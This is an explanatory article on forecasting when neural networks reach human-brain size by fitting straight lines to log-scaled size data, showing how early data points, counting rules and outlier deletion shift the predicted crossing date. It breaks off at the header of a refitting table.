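# Forecasting when neural networks reach human size: straight-line fits on a log scale and the effect of early data points

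## What is counted and how the forecast is made

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many small elements pass numbers to one another, in loose imitation of the nerve cells in a brain. In the 1950s, researchers trained single elements. By 2021, the largest language models had hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. Several authors have used this growth to forecast when networks will reach the size of the human brain. They plot each network's size on a logarithmic scale against its date, fit a straight line to the points, and extend the line to the size of the brain.

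This procedure has produced dates more than thirty years apart. A standard 2016 textbook on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered networks, predicted that networks would reach human size in the 2050s at the earliest. Alexey Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, written in 2018, gave 2021 by one count and about 2024 by another. A revised version of that article, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), added a date in the mid-2030s. The arithmetic is much the same each time, but the forecasters counted different things and used different networks as data points.

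### Neurons and parameters

The computing element is the neuron, or unit. UBC's *Lecture 24*, from a computer vision course at the University of British Columbia, defines it by its calculation. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f replaces every negative total with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

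Designers arrange neurons in layers. UBC's *Lecture Notes, Week 12* explain that the neurons in a layer share the same inputs but each have their own weights and biases. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. A layer between the inputs and the final outputs is called a hidden layer, and its neurons are called hidden units.

The lecture includes a network small enough to count by hand. Three input numbers go to a hidden layer of four neurons, whose outputs go to an output layer of two. That makes 4 + 2 = 6 neurons, since the inputs compute nothing. Each hidden neuron has three weights and each output neuron has four, so there are 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 weights. With one bias per neuron, the total is 26 parameters.

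The network has 6 neurons and 26 parameters, and the gap between the two counts grows quickly as the network widens. If every layer, including the inputs, becomes k times as wide, the network has 6k neurons and 20k² + 6k parameters. The k² term appears because each weight connects a sender to a receiver, and there are k times as many of each.

| Width of every layer | Neurons | Parameters | Parameters per neuron |
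|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 26 | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 60 | 2,060 | 34 |
| 100 times | 600 | 200,600 | 334 |
| 1,000 times | 6,000 | 20,006,000 | 3,334 |

If networks grew only by widening their layers, a line through their parameter counts would rise about twice as steeply on a logarithmic plot as a line through their neuron counts. Designers also add layers of the same width, which increases both counts roughly in proportion, so the actual ratio of the slopes is between one and two.

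Some networks have more neurons than parameters, so how large they seem depends on which is counted. In a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, one small set of weights slides across the whole picture, and many neurons share it. *Part 2* of Sebastian Raschka's book on machine learning describes such a layer, with three input channels, five output channels and a window five pixels square. It has 5 × 5 × 3 × 5 weights and five biases, for a total of 380 parameters. On a picture 100 pixels square, the window fits in 96 × 96 positions, so the five output channels produce 46,080 outputs, each of which could reasonably be counted as a neuron.

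Parameter count has become the usual measure of a network's size, partly for practical reasons. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón gathered the sizes of 139 systems for Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021). They chose parameter count because earlier work had tied it to performance, and because developers usually publish it or describe their designs in enough detail for others to estimate it.

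### The two human targets

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction between two neurons. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes the synapse as a specialized contact site that both transmits and stores signals. Synapses are compared to parameters because a trained network also stores what it has learned, in its weights. The analogy is old enough to have entered the vocabulary, and *Basic Concepts*, a chapter by Pierre Baldi, gives "synaptic weights" as another name for the parameters on a network's connections. Turchin treats one parameter as roughly one synapse without further discussion.

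Forecasters who count neurons usually use 86 billion as their target. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces that figure to a 2009 study of four brains and argues that the true average is much less certain. Before 2009 the accepted number was 100 billion, and some forecasts still use it. For synapses, the usual target is about 100 trillion, or roughly 1,000 per neuron. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites this textbook estimate along with several higher ones.

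The human brain has nearly 1,200 times as many synapses as neurons, so a forecast that confuses the two targets can be badly wrong. David Poole and Alan Mackworth note in *Foundations of Computational Agents* that large networks in 2022 had on the order of 100 billion trained parameters, approximately the number of neurons in the human brain, but that real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. Those networks were still a thousand times too small when measured against synapses, but someone who compared their parameters with neurons would conclude that they had already reached human size.

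### Why the scale is logarithmic

Network sizes cover too wide a range for an ordinary graph. On a graph 30 centimetres high with 530 billion parameters at the top, a model with 1.5 billion would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom edge, and one with 3.5 million about two thousandths of a millimetre above it. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to every order of magnitude (factor of ten). One million becomes 6, ten million becomes 7, and 100 trillion becomes 14.

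On this scale, growth at a constant percentage rate also turns into a straight line. Each doubling adds 0.301, the logarithm of 2, whether the quantity starts at a thousand or at a trillion. Hence the model behind the forecasts, the log-linear fit:

log₁₀(size) = a + b × year

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude that the trend gains in a year, and a sets the height of the line. Since a doubling adds 0.301,

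doubling time = 0.301 / b

The crossing date is the date at which the line reaches the chosen target. Putting the target in place of size and solving for the year gives

crossing date = (log₁₀(target) − a) / b

The time remaining is the distance to the target divided by the slope, so a change in the slope moves the forecast date a lot when the target is far away. A trend three orders of magnitude short of its target needs six more years at a slope of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year and twelve at 0.25.

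### From five models to a date

Turchin lists five language models with their dates and parameter counts, which is enough data for a complete example. The earliest is a small text generator by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. The three GPT models come from OpenAI, and Megatron-Turing comes from Microsoft and Nvidia. The last column shows the fitted line's value at each date.

| Model | Date | Parameters | log₁₀ | Fitted line |
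|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's network | 2015 | 3.5 million | 6.54 | 6.19 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 110 million | 8.04 | 8.85 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 9.18 | 9.38 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 11.24 | 10.53 |
| Megatron-Turing | October 2021 | 530 billion | 11.72 | 11.77 |

No straight line passes through all five points, so the forecaster needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Squaring stops gaps above the line from cancelling gaps below it. It also gives large gaps more weight. A single gap of 2 adds as much to the sum as four gaps of 1, so the fitted line will tilt a good deal to shorten one large gap, even if that lengthens several small ones.

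A formula gives the best slope directly. For each point, it multiplies the difference from the average date by the difference from the average log size. The slope is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the squared date differences.

Time is counted in years from the start of 2015, because with calendar years the intercept a would be about −1,780, the logarithm of an absurdly small network in the year 0. Turchin gives no month for Karpathy's network, so the date used here is the middle of 2015. The average date is then 4.06 years and the average log size is 9.35. Multiplying each date's distance from its average by the matching log size's distance from its average, then adding the products, gives 19.76. The squared date distances sum to 22.29, so the slope is b = 19.76 / 22.29 = 0.886. A least-squares line passes through the point of averages, so a = 9.35 − 0.886 × 4.06 = 5.75.

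A slope of 0.886 means that parameter counts grow by a factor of 7.7 a year and double about every four months (0.301 / 0.886 = 0.34 years). The line reaches 100 trillion, the number of synapses, in the spring of 2024, 9.3 years after the start of 2015 ((14 − 5.75) / 0.886 = 9.3). A forecaster who compared parameters with neurons instead would get late 2020, when the line reaches 86 billion.

The points do not lie close to the line. GPT-3 was about five times as large as the line's value for its date, and GPT-1 was less than a sixth of the value for its date. The line also rises by more than a factor of 100 in the two and a half years between the last model and the crossing date.

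Raising the estimate of the brain's synapses fivefold to 500 trillion, the top of the range that Turchin quotes, delays the crossing date by only nine or ten months because the trend is so steep. If network size doubled every two years, the same change would delay the date by more than four and a half years.

### What the forecast assumes

Least squares fits a straight line even to points that clearly curve. Extending that line assumes that the percentage growth rate was constant throughout the period and will stay constant until the crossing date. The fit provides no evidence that the rate will stay constant. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as the price of computing or companies' reasons for wanting larger networks. Growth by a factor of 7.7 a year amounts to about 27,000-fold growth in five years, and someone would have to pay for the computers this requires.

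The target also has to be meaningful, because the formula gives a date for any large number. Goriely mentions that astronomers long put the number of stars in the Milky Way at 100 billion, and a line that reaches the brain's neuron count will reach that number at nearly the same time. The brain's count is relevant only if size has a lot to do with ability and an artificial neuron or parameter does something like the work of its biological counterpart. There are good reasons to doubt the second condition. The UBC slides say that neural networks do not model how the brain, or even a single neuron, works. Poole and Mackworth point to a millimetre-long roundworm with 302 neurons, whose behaviour is too complex for simple models of neurons to explain.

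Finally, the points have to be comparable, and the five-model example is weakest in this respect. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón caution in their Epoch AI article that parameter counts are hardly comparable across fields of application, or even across designs. Their example is mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input and so can reach a high count with far less computation per parameter. The choice of networks also matters, because a plot of the largest network of each year can have quite a different slope from a plot of typical networks, and either could be labelled "network size".

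The list above mixes the two. Karpathy's network was a small demonstration, while the later entries were among the largest language models of their day. In 2012, three years before Karpathy's network, Google built an image-recognition network with one billion parameters, nearly 300 times as many. Turchin regards Google's network as an outlier, a demonstration of what the technology could do, and it was not a language model. But replacing Karpathy's network with Google's, while keeping the other four points, lowers the slope from 0.886 to 0.266 and moves the crossing date from 2024 to 2034.

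## Why one early point can change the slope

The effect of a single network, such as Google's, on the slope depends on its date. In most plots of network size, the oldest networks affect the slope most because they are few and their dates are far from the rest.

### The slope as a weighted sum

The slope formula from the five-model example follows from minimizing the squared gaps. Let X be a network's date minus the average date, and Y its log size minus the average log size. Since the line passes through the point of averages, its equation is Y = bX. Each point misses it by Y − bX, and the sum of the squared gaps is

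Σ(Y − bX)² = ΣY² − 2bΣXY + b²ΣX²

where Σ means "add up over all the points". Plotted against b, this sum is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

b = ΣXY / ΣX²

The denominator has the standard name Sxx. The date differences themselves add up to zero, so subtracting the average log size from every point makes no difference to the numerator. The formula therefore simplifies to

b = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, with wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Sxx

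where x̄ is the average date and the y's are the plain log sizes. The slope is a weighted sum of the log sizes, and the weights depend only on the dates.

A network at the average date has a weight of zero. According to OnlineStatBook, an online statistics textbook, such a point has no influence on the slope, whatever its value. Later networks have positive weights, so making one larger steepens the line, while earlier networks have negative weights, so making one larger flattens it. The further a network's date is from the average, the more its size affects the slope.

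### Six invented networks

Five invented networks, dated 1990, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010, have 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million neurons. The base-10 logarithms of their sizes are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so they lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.2 per year, which means size doubles every 1.5 years. The line reaches 100 billion neurons, the older figure for the human brain, in 2035.

Adding a sixth network, dated 1960 and with ten neurons, lowers the average date from 2000 to 1993.3 and the average log size from 4 to 3.5.

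| Date | log₁₀ size | X | Y | X² | XY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1 | −33.3 | −2.5 | 1,111.1 | 83.3 |
| 1990 | 2 | −3.3 | −1.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| 1995 | 3 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 2000 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 44.4 | 3.3 |
| 2005 | 5 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 136.1 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 6 | 16.7 | 2.5 | 277.8 | 41.7 |
| Sum | | | | 1,583.3 | 150.0 |

The slope is 150 / 1,583.3 = 0.095, less than half of what it was. The doubling time rises to 3.2 years, and the crossing date becomes

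1993.3 + (11 − 3.5) / 0.0947 = 2072.5

Including a single network with ten neurons moves the forecast date 37 years later. This 1960 network has so much influence because it accounts for 70% of Sxx, as the X² column shows, while the networks of 1990, 1995 and 2000 together account for less than 4%.

The forecast is also very sensitive to errors in that one old number. The crossing date would be 2092 if the 1960 network had 100 neurons, and 2059 if it had only one.

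### Leverage and influence

Statisticians measure a point's potential to move the line by its leverage:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx

Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson from a course on regression, explains that a point's leverage is the weight of its own value in the fitted value at that point. The 1960 network's leverage is 1/6 + 1,111.1 / 1,583.3 = 0.87. If that network were ten times as large, the line's value at 1960 would rise by 0.87 orders of magnitude. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and for a straight line they add up to 2. In the five-model example, Karpathy's network had a leverage of 0.77, and Google's, which replaced it, had 0.90.

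High leverage does not guarantee that a point changes anything. The University of Georgia's *Unusual and Influential Data*, a set of lecture notes, gives a rule of thumb: influence is leverage multiplied by discrepancy, the point's distance from the pattern of the others. An exact formula gives the change in slope when the forecaster deletes a point:

change in slope = −(x − x̄) × e / [Sxx × (1 − h)]

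Here e is the residual, the point's vertical gap from the line fitted to all the data. The 1960 network lies 0.66 orders of magnitude above the six-point line, so deleting it raises the slope by 33.3 × 0.66 / (1,583.3 × 0.13), or about 0.105, from 0.095 back to 0.2.

Refitting the line with each point left out in turn is known as a leave-one-out check:

| Network left out | Leverage | Gap from six-point line | Slope without it | Crossing date without it |
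|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.87 | +0.66 | 0.200 | 2035 |
| 1990 | 0.17 | −1.18 | 0.092 | 2072 |
| 1995 | 0.17 | −0.66 | 0.096 | 2070 |
| 2000 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.095 | 2071 |
| 2005 | 0.25 | +0.39 | 0.091 | 2076 |
| 2010 | 0.34 | +0.92 | 0.080 | 2090 |

A point's gap from the fitted line is a poor guide to its effect on the forecast. The 1990 network is nearly twice as far from the line as the 1960 network, yet removing it leaves the crossing date in 2072. The 1960 network has a small gap because it has pulled the line towards itself. Dividing its gap by 1 − h gives 5.0, its distance in orders of magnitude from the line through the other five networks. It is therefore an extreme outlier from the later trend, even though it is unremarkable in the six-point fit.

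Some standard rules for flagging unusual points cannot flag any point in a dataset this small. Penn State gives a common cut-off of 3 for standardized residuals, which are residuals divided by their estimated standard deviation, but no standardized residual can exceed 2 when a straight line is fitted to six points. A common rule for leverage flags anything above three times the average, which here would require a leverage above 1, and that is impossible. The stricter version, twice the average, does flag the 1960 network. Cook's distance, which combines residual and leverage, also flags it. Values above 1 suggest an influential point, and the 1960 network scores 13.2, while no other network scores above 0.41.

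Leave-one-out checks can miss the effect of early points when there are two of them. Suppose there was also a network with ten neurons in 1965. The seven-point line crosses at the end of 2073. Leaving out the 1960 network moves the crossing only to 2063, and leaving out the 1965 network moves it to 2072, because the remaining early network still keeps the slope low. Leaving out both moves it to 2035. With both included, neither network has even twice the average leverage. Penn State describes the same problem in data on infection risk at 112 American hospitals, where the usual checks miss two hospitals with very long patient stays because each masks the other's effect. The graph in the 2016 deep learning textbook has several early networks, so removing them one at a time could miss their combined effect.

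### Early points above and below the later trend

The 1960 network delays the crossing date because it lies above the later trend. An early point below that trend would make the date earlier. Suppose the sixth network instead dates from 1985, when the line through the other five gives ten neurons. If the 1985 network has exactly ten neurons, the crossing date stays at 2035, even though the network's leverage is 0.52. If it has 100, the slope falls to 0.171 and the crossing date is later, in 2040. If it has only one, the slope rises to 0.229 and the crossing date is earlier, in 2031.

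In practice, an early point is more likely to delay the forecast than to bring it forward. No network has fewer than one neuron, and the later trend, extended backwards, falls below one neuron before 1980. Every network older than that must lie above the trend, so adding it can only delay the forecast. The same applies to real data whenever recent growth has been so fast that the trend, extended back to the 1950s, falls below one neuron.

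In the five-model example, both candidates for the early point lie above the line through the four later language models, Karpathy's network by about 1.5 orders of magnitude and Google's by more than seven. Google's network therefore flattens the line much more.

### Good and bad reasons for deleting a point

Dropping the 1960 network and reporting 2035 is legitimate only if there is a good reason to exclude that network other than its effect on the forecast.

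One good reason to exclude an early point is that it belongs to a different category. If the forecast is about the largest networks of their time, and the 1960 network was a classroom demonstration, that network should not be in the dataset. The forecaster must then apply the same rule to the other five. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) openly applies a selection rule to a different trend, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Its line uses only the 10 models out of 32 whose names contain "gpt", but the graph includes all 32 and marks the chosen ones in red, so readers can see what the rule excluded even if they think it is arbitrary.

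Measurement error is another good reason, since one bad number can produce a false finding. The University of Georgia notes discuss a study that compared the measured and self-reported weights of 183 people who exercised regularly. Someone had wrongly entered one woman's measured weight as 166 kilograms. This error made light women appear to overstate their weight and heavy women appear to understate it. The pattern almost disappeared when the entry was corrected. But error cannot explain the 1960 network's distance from the later trend, because the network would need to have one ten-thousandth of a neuron to lie on that trend.

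A stronger argument for deleting the 1960 point is that it comes from a period with a different growth trend. The invented networks grew by one order of magnitude in the 30 years to 1990 and by four in the next 20. If computers became much cheaper around 1990, or researchers found a way to train larger networks, the earlier growth rate may be a poor guide to the later one. This is a claim about causes, so it needs evidence from outside the graph. It also makes it harder to justify extending the current rate for another 25 years, because a growth rate that rose sixfold once could change again.

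Deleting the point because 2072 looks too late is circular. A forecaster who already expects human-sized networks in the 2030s and looks for something wrong with the data will find a test that flags the 1960 network, because there are so many tests to choose from. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of measures. *Big little lies*, a survey of ways to obtain a desired statistical result, cites a review that listed 39 techniques for identifying outliers. It helps to ask whether the forecaster would have removed the same network if including it had made the forecast date earlier.

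*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* used a simulation to measure how removing one data point affects the rate of false positives. It drew a million samples of each size from a population with an average of zero and tested whether each sample's average differed from zero. By design, 5% of these tests gave a false positive. Removing the most negative value from each sample and repeating the test made false positives noticeably more common. The increase was largest in small samples, and many plots of network size have few data points.

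Forecasters' hunches also don't have a good enough record to justify overriding the data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which projections from past costs and production outperformed experts' forecasts of energy technology costs. The comparison covered established technologies with fairly regular data, so it doesn't show that a line fitted to six networks is reliable, but it does suggest that a date seeming wrong is weak evidence against the fit.

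When the reason is uncertain, Penn State recommends fitting the line both with and without the point and reporting both results. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* adds that researchers should look for independent evidence that the excluded point was faulty and state their criteria for exclusion. For the six networks, the report would give both 2035 and 2072 and explain that the date depends on whether the fit includes one network from 1960.

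A larger dataset does not necessarily remove the problem. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, searched for the small sets of observations that most affected the results of published economic studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. Standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, do not show this fragility. Broderick and colleagues advise treating fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. This advice applies to forecasts of network size, which always concern a different population, the networks that nobody has built yet.

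### The case for keeping early data

Data from a short period can make a temporary burst of growth look like a long-term trend. Suppose the invented networks grow in a repeating cycle, in which size increases by one order of magnitude over 30 slow years and then by four over 20 fast years. The five networks from 1990 to 2010 all fall within a fast period. They fit a straight line perfectly and show no sign that growth is about to slow. Under this cycle, size reaches 10 million neurons in 2040 and 100 billion in 2060. The forecast without the 1960 network would be 25 years too early, and the forecast with it would be 12 years too late.

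*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives some evidence on how much old data helps. Farmer and Lafond took historical costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made forecasts from each point in the past, using only the data available up to then, and compared them with the actual later costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

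Their model differs from the usual log-linear fit. In a log-linear fit, an unusually large network is a temporary departure, and the next one should be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed that each year's log cost equals the previous year's, plus a constant drift, plus a random shock. Shocks then accumulate, and the forecast starts from the latest observation. The estimate of the drift is simply

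(last value − first value) / years between them

so only two points determine it. For the six networks this gives (6 − 1) / 50 = 0.1 orders of magnitude per year and a crossing date of 2060. Switching to this model makes the forecast depend even more directly on the first point. But it also corrects a real defect of the six-point line, which in 2010 stands at about an eighth of the size of the network that exists in that year.

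When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window in their tests from 4 yearly changes to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as they would if each technology's average rate of progress stayed constant. If rates had changed often, old data would have become misleading and short windows would have done better. Some technologies did have structural breaks, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

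In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the window. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. At 20 years, a window of 5 gives 20 + 80 = 100 and a window of 16 gives 20 + 25 = 45, which reduces the typical error by about a third. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicted, because shocks in successive years tended to go in the same direction. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no detectable bias. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the forecasts.

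This is a respectable record for constant percentage growth, though not all of it applies to network size. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. They tested costs, and remarked that production seemed more likely to depart systematically from exponential growth. Companies choose and pay for network size, so it may have more in common with production. Yearly cost data also have no 30-year gap like the one between the first two invented networks.

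Using a different formula would not necessarily help. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, and steady exponential improvement was a close second. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these two formulas made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no method is generally accepted as best.

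### Robust fits, resampling and breaks

Several statistical methods are meant to reduce the dependence on one point, but applying any of them to the six networks requires an assumption about the 1960 point.

The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. Six points make 15 pairs. The ten pairs of later networks all have a slope of 0.2, and the five pairs that include the 1960 network have slopes between 0.033 and 0.1. The median is 0.2, so the crossing date is 2035, the same as it would be without the 1960 network.

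This method is still sensitive to the 1965 network. Adding it brings the total to 21 pairs, 11 of which have slopes below 0.2, and the median slope drops to 0.111. If the height of the line is also set by a median, the crossing date jumps to 2059. The method protects against a small minority of outliers, but it doesn't show whether the minority or the majority is the better guide to the future.

Bootstrapping measures how much a result varies with the choice of data. One of the compilers of Epoch AI's parameter data suggested it for trends in record-setting models. A computer draws six points at random from the original six, allowing repeats, fits a line to them, and does this thousands of times. Each sample has a (5/6)⁶ chance, or about one third, of missing the 1960 network. The samples that miss it all give 2035, and the rest give 2058 or later, so the average of all the samples would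 be a poor summary. The method shows how much the forecast depends on the 1960 network, but it doesn't show which forecast is better.

A line with a structural break can change slope at some date. One such line rises by 0.033 a year until 1990 and by 0.2 a year afterwards. Another stays flat at ten neurons until 1985 and then rises by 0.2 a year. Both pass through all six points, so the data do not determine when the break happened. Both also reach human size in 2035, so adding the break has the same effect on the forecast as deleting the 1960 network. The perfect fit means little, because the model has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a height and a break date) for six points. The model also assumes no second break before 2035.

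Growth may instead have accelerated gradually. The neuroscience blog xcorr gives a real example, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. A 2011 study had found a doubling time of 7.4 years, later updated to 6. Using newer data and a method that gives more weight to large recent counts, xcorr fitted a straight line on the logarithmic scale and got 4.5 years. The early data were useful here because the line fitted them badly, which showed that a straight line was the wrong shape. A curve with accelerating growth fitted better and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years. One of the original researchers then reanalysed the data and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

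### How wide the uncertainty should be

A prediction interval replaces the single line with a range. For a log-linear fit, the range at date x₀ is

fitted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

where s measures the typical gap between the points and the line, and t depends on the number of points and the chosen level of confidence. The last term under the root makes the interval widen with distance from the average date. For the six networks, s is 0.91, and t is 2.78 at 95% confidence. The interval extends 3.0 orders of magnitude either side of the line in 2015, 3.8 in 2035 and 5.7 in 2072. It includes 100 billion neurons at every date from 2033 to 2239. The crossing date of 2035 is thus compatible with the six-point fit, as is a date in the 23rd century.

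If we delete the 1960 network, the remaining five points lie exactly on a line, so s is zero and this interval shrinks to the single year 2035. Real data never fit a line this well, but removing the points that disagree with a trend still makes the forecast look more precise, whether or not it has become more accurate.

Even without deletions, the formula assumes that the straight line is correct and that the gaps are independent. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found intervals based on past residuals too narrow. Their own intervals allow for accumulating shocks and draw on the forecast errors of many technologies. With 33 years of data on solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, they still gave a roughly 5% probability that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

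## The "Deep Learning" textbook graph: human size in the 2050s

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from *Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. A graph in its introductory chapter plots twenty artificial neural networks by date and number of neurons, from the perceptron of 1958 to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. A straight trend line, extended past the last network, reaches the number of neurons in the human brain in 2056.

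According to the caption, networks have doubled in size roughly every 2.4 years "since the introduction of hidden units". That is about 33% a year, or tenfold every eight years. "Deep Learning" predicted that the trend would continue for decades and that, unless new technologies allowed faster scaling, networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s". An early draft of the chapter gave the year as 2056.

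The graph also marks several animals for scale, using neuron counts from Wikipedia. The dates below assume that neural networks double in size every 2.4 years and reach human size in 2056.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Date when the line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 1989 |
| Leech | 10,000 | 2001 |
| Ant | 250,000 | 2012 |
| Bee | 960,000 | 2017 |
| Frog | 16 million | 2026 |
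| Octopus | 300 to 500 million | 2036 to 2038 |
| Human | 86 billion | 2056 |

The authors mainly wanted to explain why neural networks had achieved so little before the 2000s. They remarked that networks with fewer neurons than a leech could hardly have solved sophisticated problems, and that even the networks of their own day were smaller than a frog's nervous system.

They also had a reason to count neurons instead of connections. A second graph in the chapter shows that artificial networks had for decades been within an order of magnitude of mammalian brains in connections per neuron, with some nearly matching a cat, but they were far behind in number of neurons. If connections per neuron stay close to the brain's figure, a forecast based on connections should give a similar date.

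### How many neurons each network had

The book plots the neuron counts but doesn't list them. The counts in the next table come from the networks' designs, not from the graph. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip originally made for video games that also speeds up the training of networks.

| Network | Year | Neurons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | 1 | design |
| Adaptive linear element | 1960 | 1 | design |
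| Neocognitron | 1980 | 11,000 | design |
| Early back-propagation network | 1986 | 20 | rough |
| Recurrent network for speech | 1991 | 200 | rough |
| Multilayer perceptron for speech | 1991 | 100 | rough |
| Mean field sigmoid belief network | 1996 | 100 | rough |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 8,100 | design |
| Echo state network | 2004 | 1,000 | design |
| Deep belief network | 2006 | 3,000 | design |
| GPU convolutional network | 2006 | 3,000 | rough |
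| Deep Boltzmann machine | 2009 | 5,000 | rough |
| GPU deep belief network | 2009 | 50,000 | rough |
| Unsupervised convolutional network | 2009 | 100,000 | rough |
| GPU multilayer perceptron | 2010 | 7,500 | design |
| OMP-1 network | 2011 | 50,000 | rough |
| Distributed autoencoder | 2012 | 1 million | rough |
| Multi-GPU convolutional network (AlexNet) | 2012 | 650,000 | its designers' count |
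| Convolutional network on off-the-shelf hardware | 2013 | 3 million | rough |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 3.2 million | design |

The distributed autoencoder is the Google network with one billion parameters that changed the slope so much in the five-model example.

For convolutional networks, these counts include every neuron in each map, a grid of neurons that share weights. LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, had six maps of 28 × 28 neurons, six of 14 × 14, sixteen of 10 × 10 and sixteen of 5 × 5, followed by layers of 120, 84 and 10. The total is

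4,704 + 1,176 + 1,600 + 400 + 120 + 84 + 10 = 8,094

Counting each map as a single neuron would give only 258. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a pattern recognizer, is large for the same reason. It had 11,064 neurons but only 144 maps, 24 in each of six layers. The counting rule is therefore part of the reason it sits far above the other early networks.

The eleven rough counts are order-of-magnitude estimates. Some researchers trained networks of several sizes in the same study. For other networks, the total depends on whether it includes neurons whose outputs the next layer merges. Any of these counts could easily be off by a factor of three.

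### Which networks the line includes

The perceptron and the adaptive linear element appear on the graph but had no trained hidden units, so the caption implies that the fit excludes them. Refitting the data supports this reading.

For the other eighteen networks, the average date is 2003.2 and the average log size is 4.02. The products of the date and size differences from these averages sum to 199.4, and the squared date differences sum to 1,802.5. The slope is 199.4 / 1,802.5 = 0.111 orders of magnitude per year, so size doubles every 2.7 years. The line reaches 86 billion neurons (a log size of 10.93) in 2066. Including the first two networks gives a doubling time of 3.1 years and a crossing date of 2074.

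Neither fit matches the book's doubling time of 2.4 years and date of 2056, but the eighteen-network fit needs only a modest correction. If the six rough counts between 2009 and 2013 were four times as large, its line would have a doubling time of 2.4 years and would cross in 2057. For the twenty-network fit to give 2.4 years, the same counts would have to be about 126 times as large. The 2013 network would then have nearly 400 million neurons, which contradicts the book's statement that networks at the time were smaller than a frog's nervous system.

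The textbook's trend line probably includes the neocognitron. Without it, the line has a doubling time of only 1.9 years. Dividing the same six counts by 18 would raise this to 2.4 years, but the line would then reach human size in 2063.

So the line very probably starts in 1980. It is also clear why the authors would not want it to start in 1958. Extended backwards, the book's line falls below one neuron before 1969 and reaches about a twentieth of a neuron in 1958, so including the perceptron would flatten it.

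### When hidden units began

Leaving out the first two networks because they lacked hidden units is a legitimate rule, but it is hard to apply. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) describes a 1964 network for spotting tanks in photographs, with 24 hidden neurons and one output neuron. Its designers set the hidden weights with a statistical formula and used a learning rule only for the output. Adding this network to the eighteen moves the crossing date from 2066 to 2079.

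A stricter reading would count only hidden units trained by back-propagation, the method modern networks use, which works backwards from the output error to find how to change each weight. The earliest such network on the graph dates from 1986, and starting the fit there moves the crossing date to 2047. The three interpretations of "the introduction of hidden units" therefore give dates that span 32 years, although they differ by only two networks.

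Even the perceptron's size is uncertain. The textbook treats it as a single weighted sum, which makes it one neuron. The machine that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, built around 1960 had eight output units and 512 intermediate units with fixed random connections. If we count all 520, the line fitted to the twenty networks reaches human size in 2092 instead of 2074.

The graph also omits some networks from before 1960. Liu mentions SNARC, a machine of 40 artificial neurons that Marvin Minsky built in 1951 to simulate a rat in a maze. Adding SNARC and the tank network to the original twenty networks gives a crossing date of 2089. Neither was important to the growth of modern networks, but including them moves the forecast by 15 years.

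### Refitting the data

The next table gives the slope in orders of magnitude per year and the doubling time in years. The last column shows how far each crossing date would typically move if each rough count were independently off by about a factor of three.

| Networks in the fit | Slope | Doubling time | Crossing date | Effect of count errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
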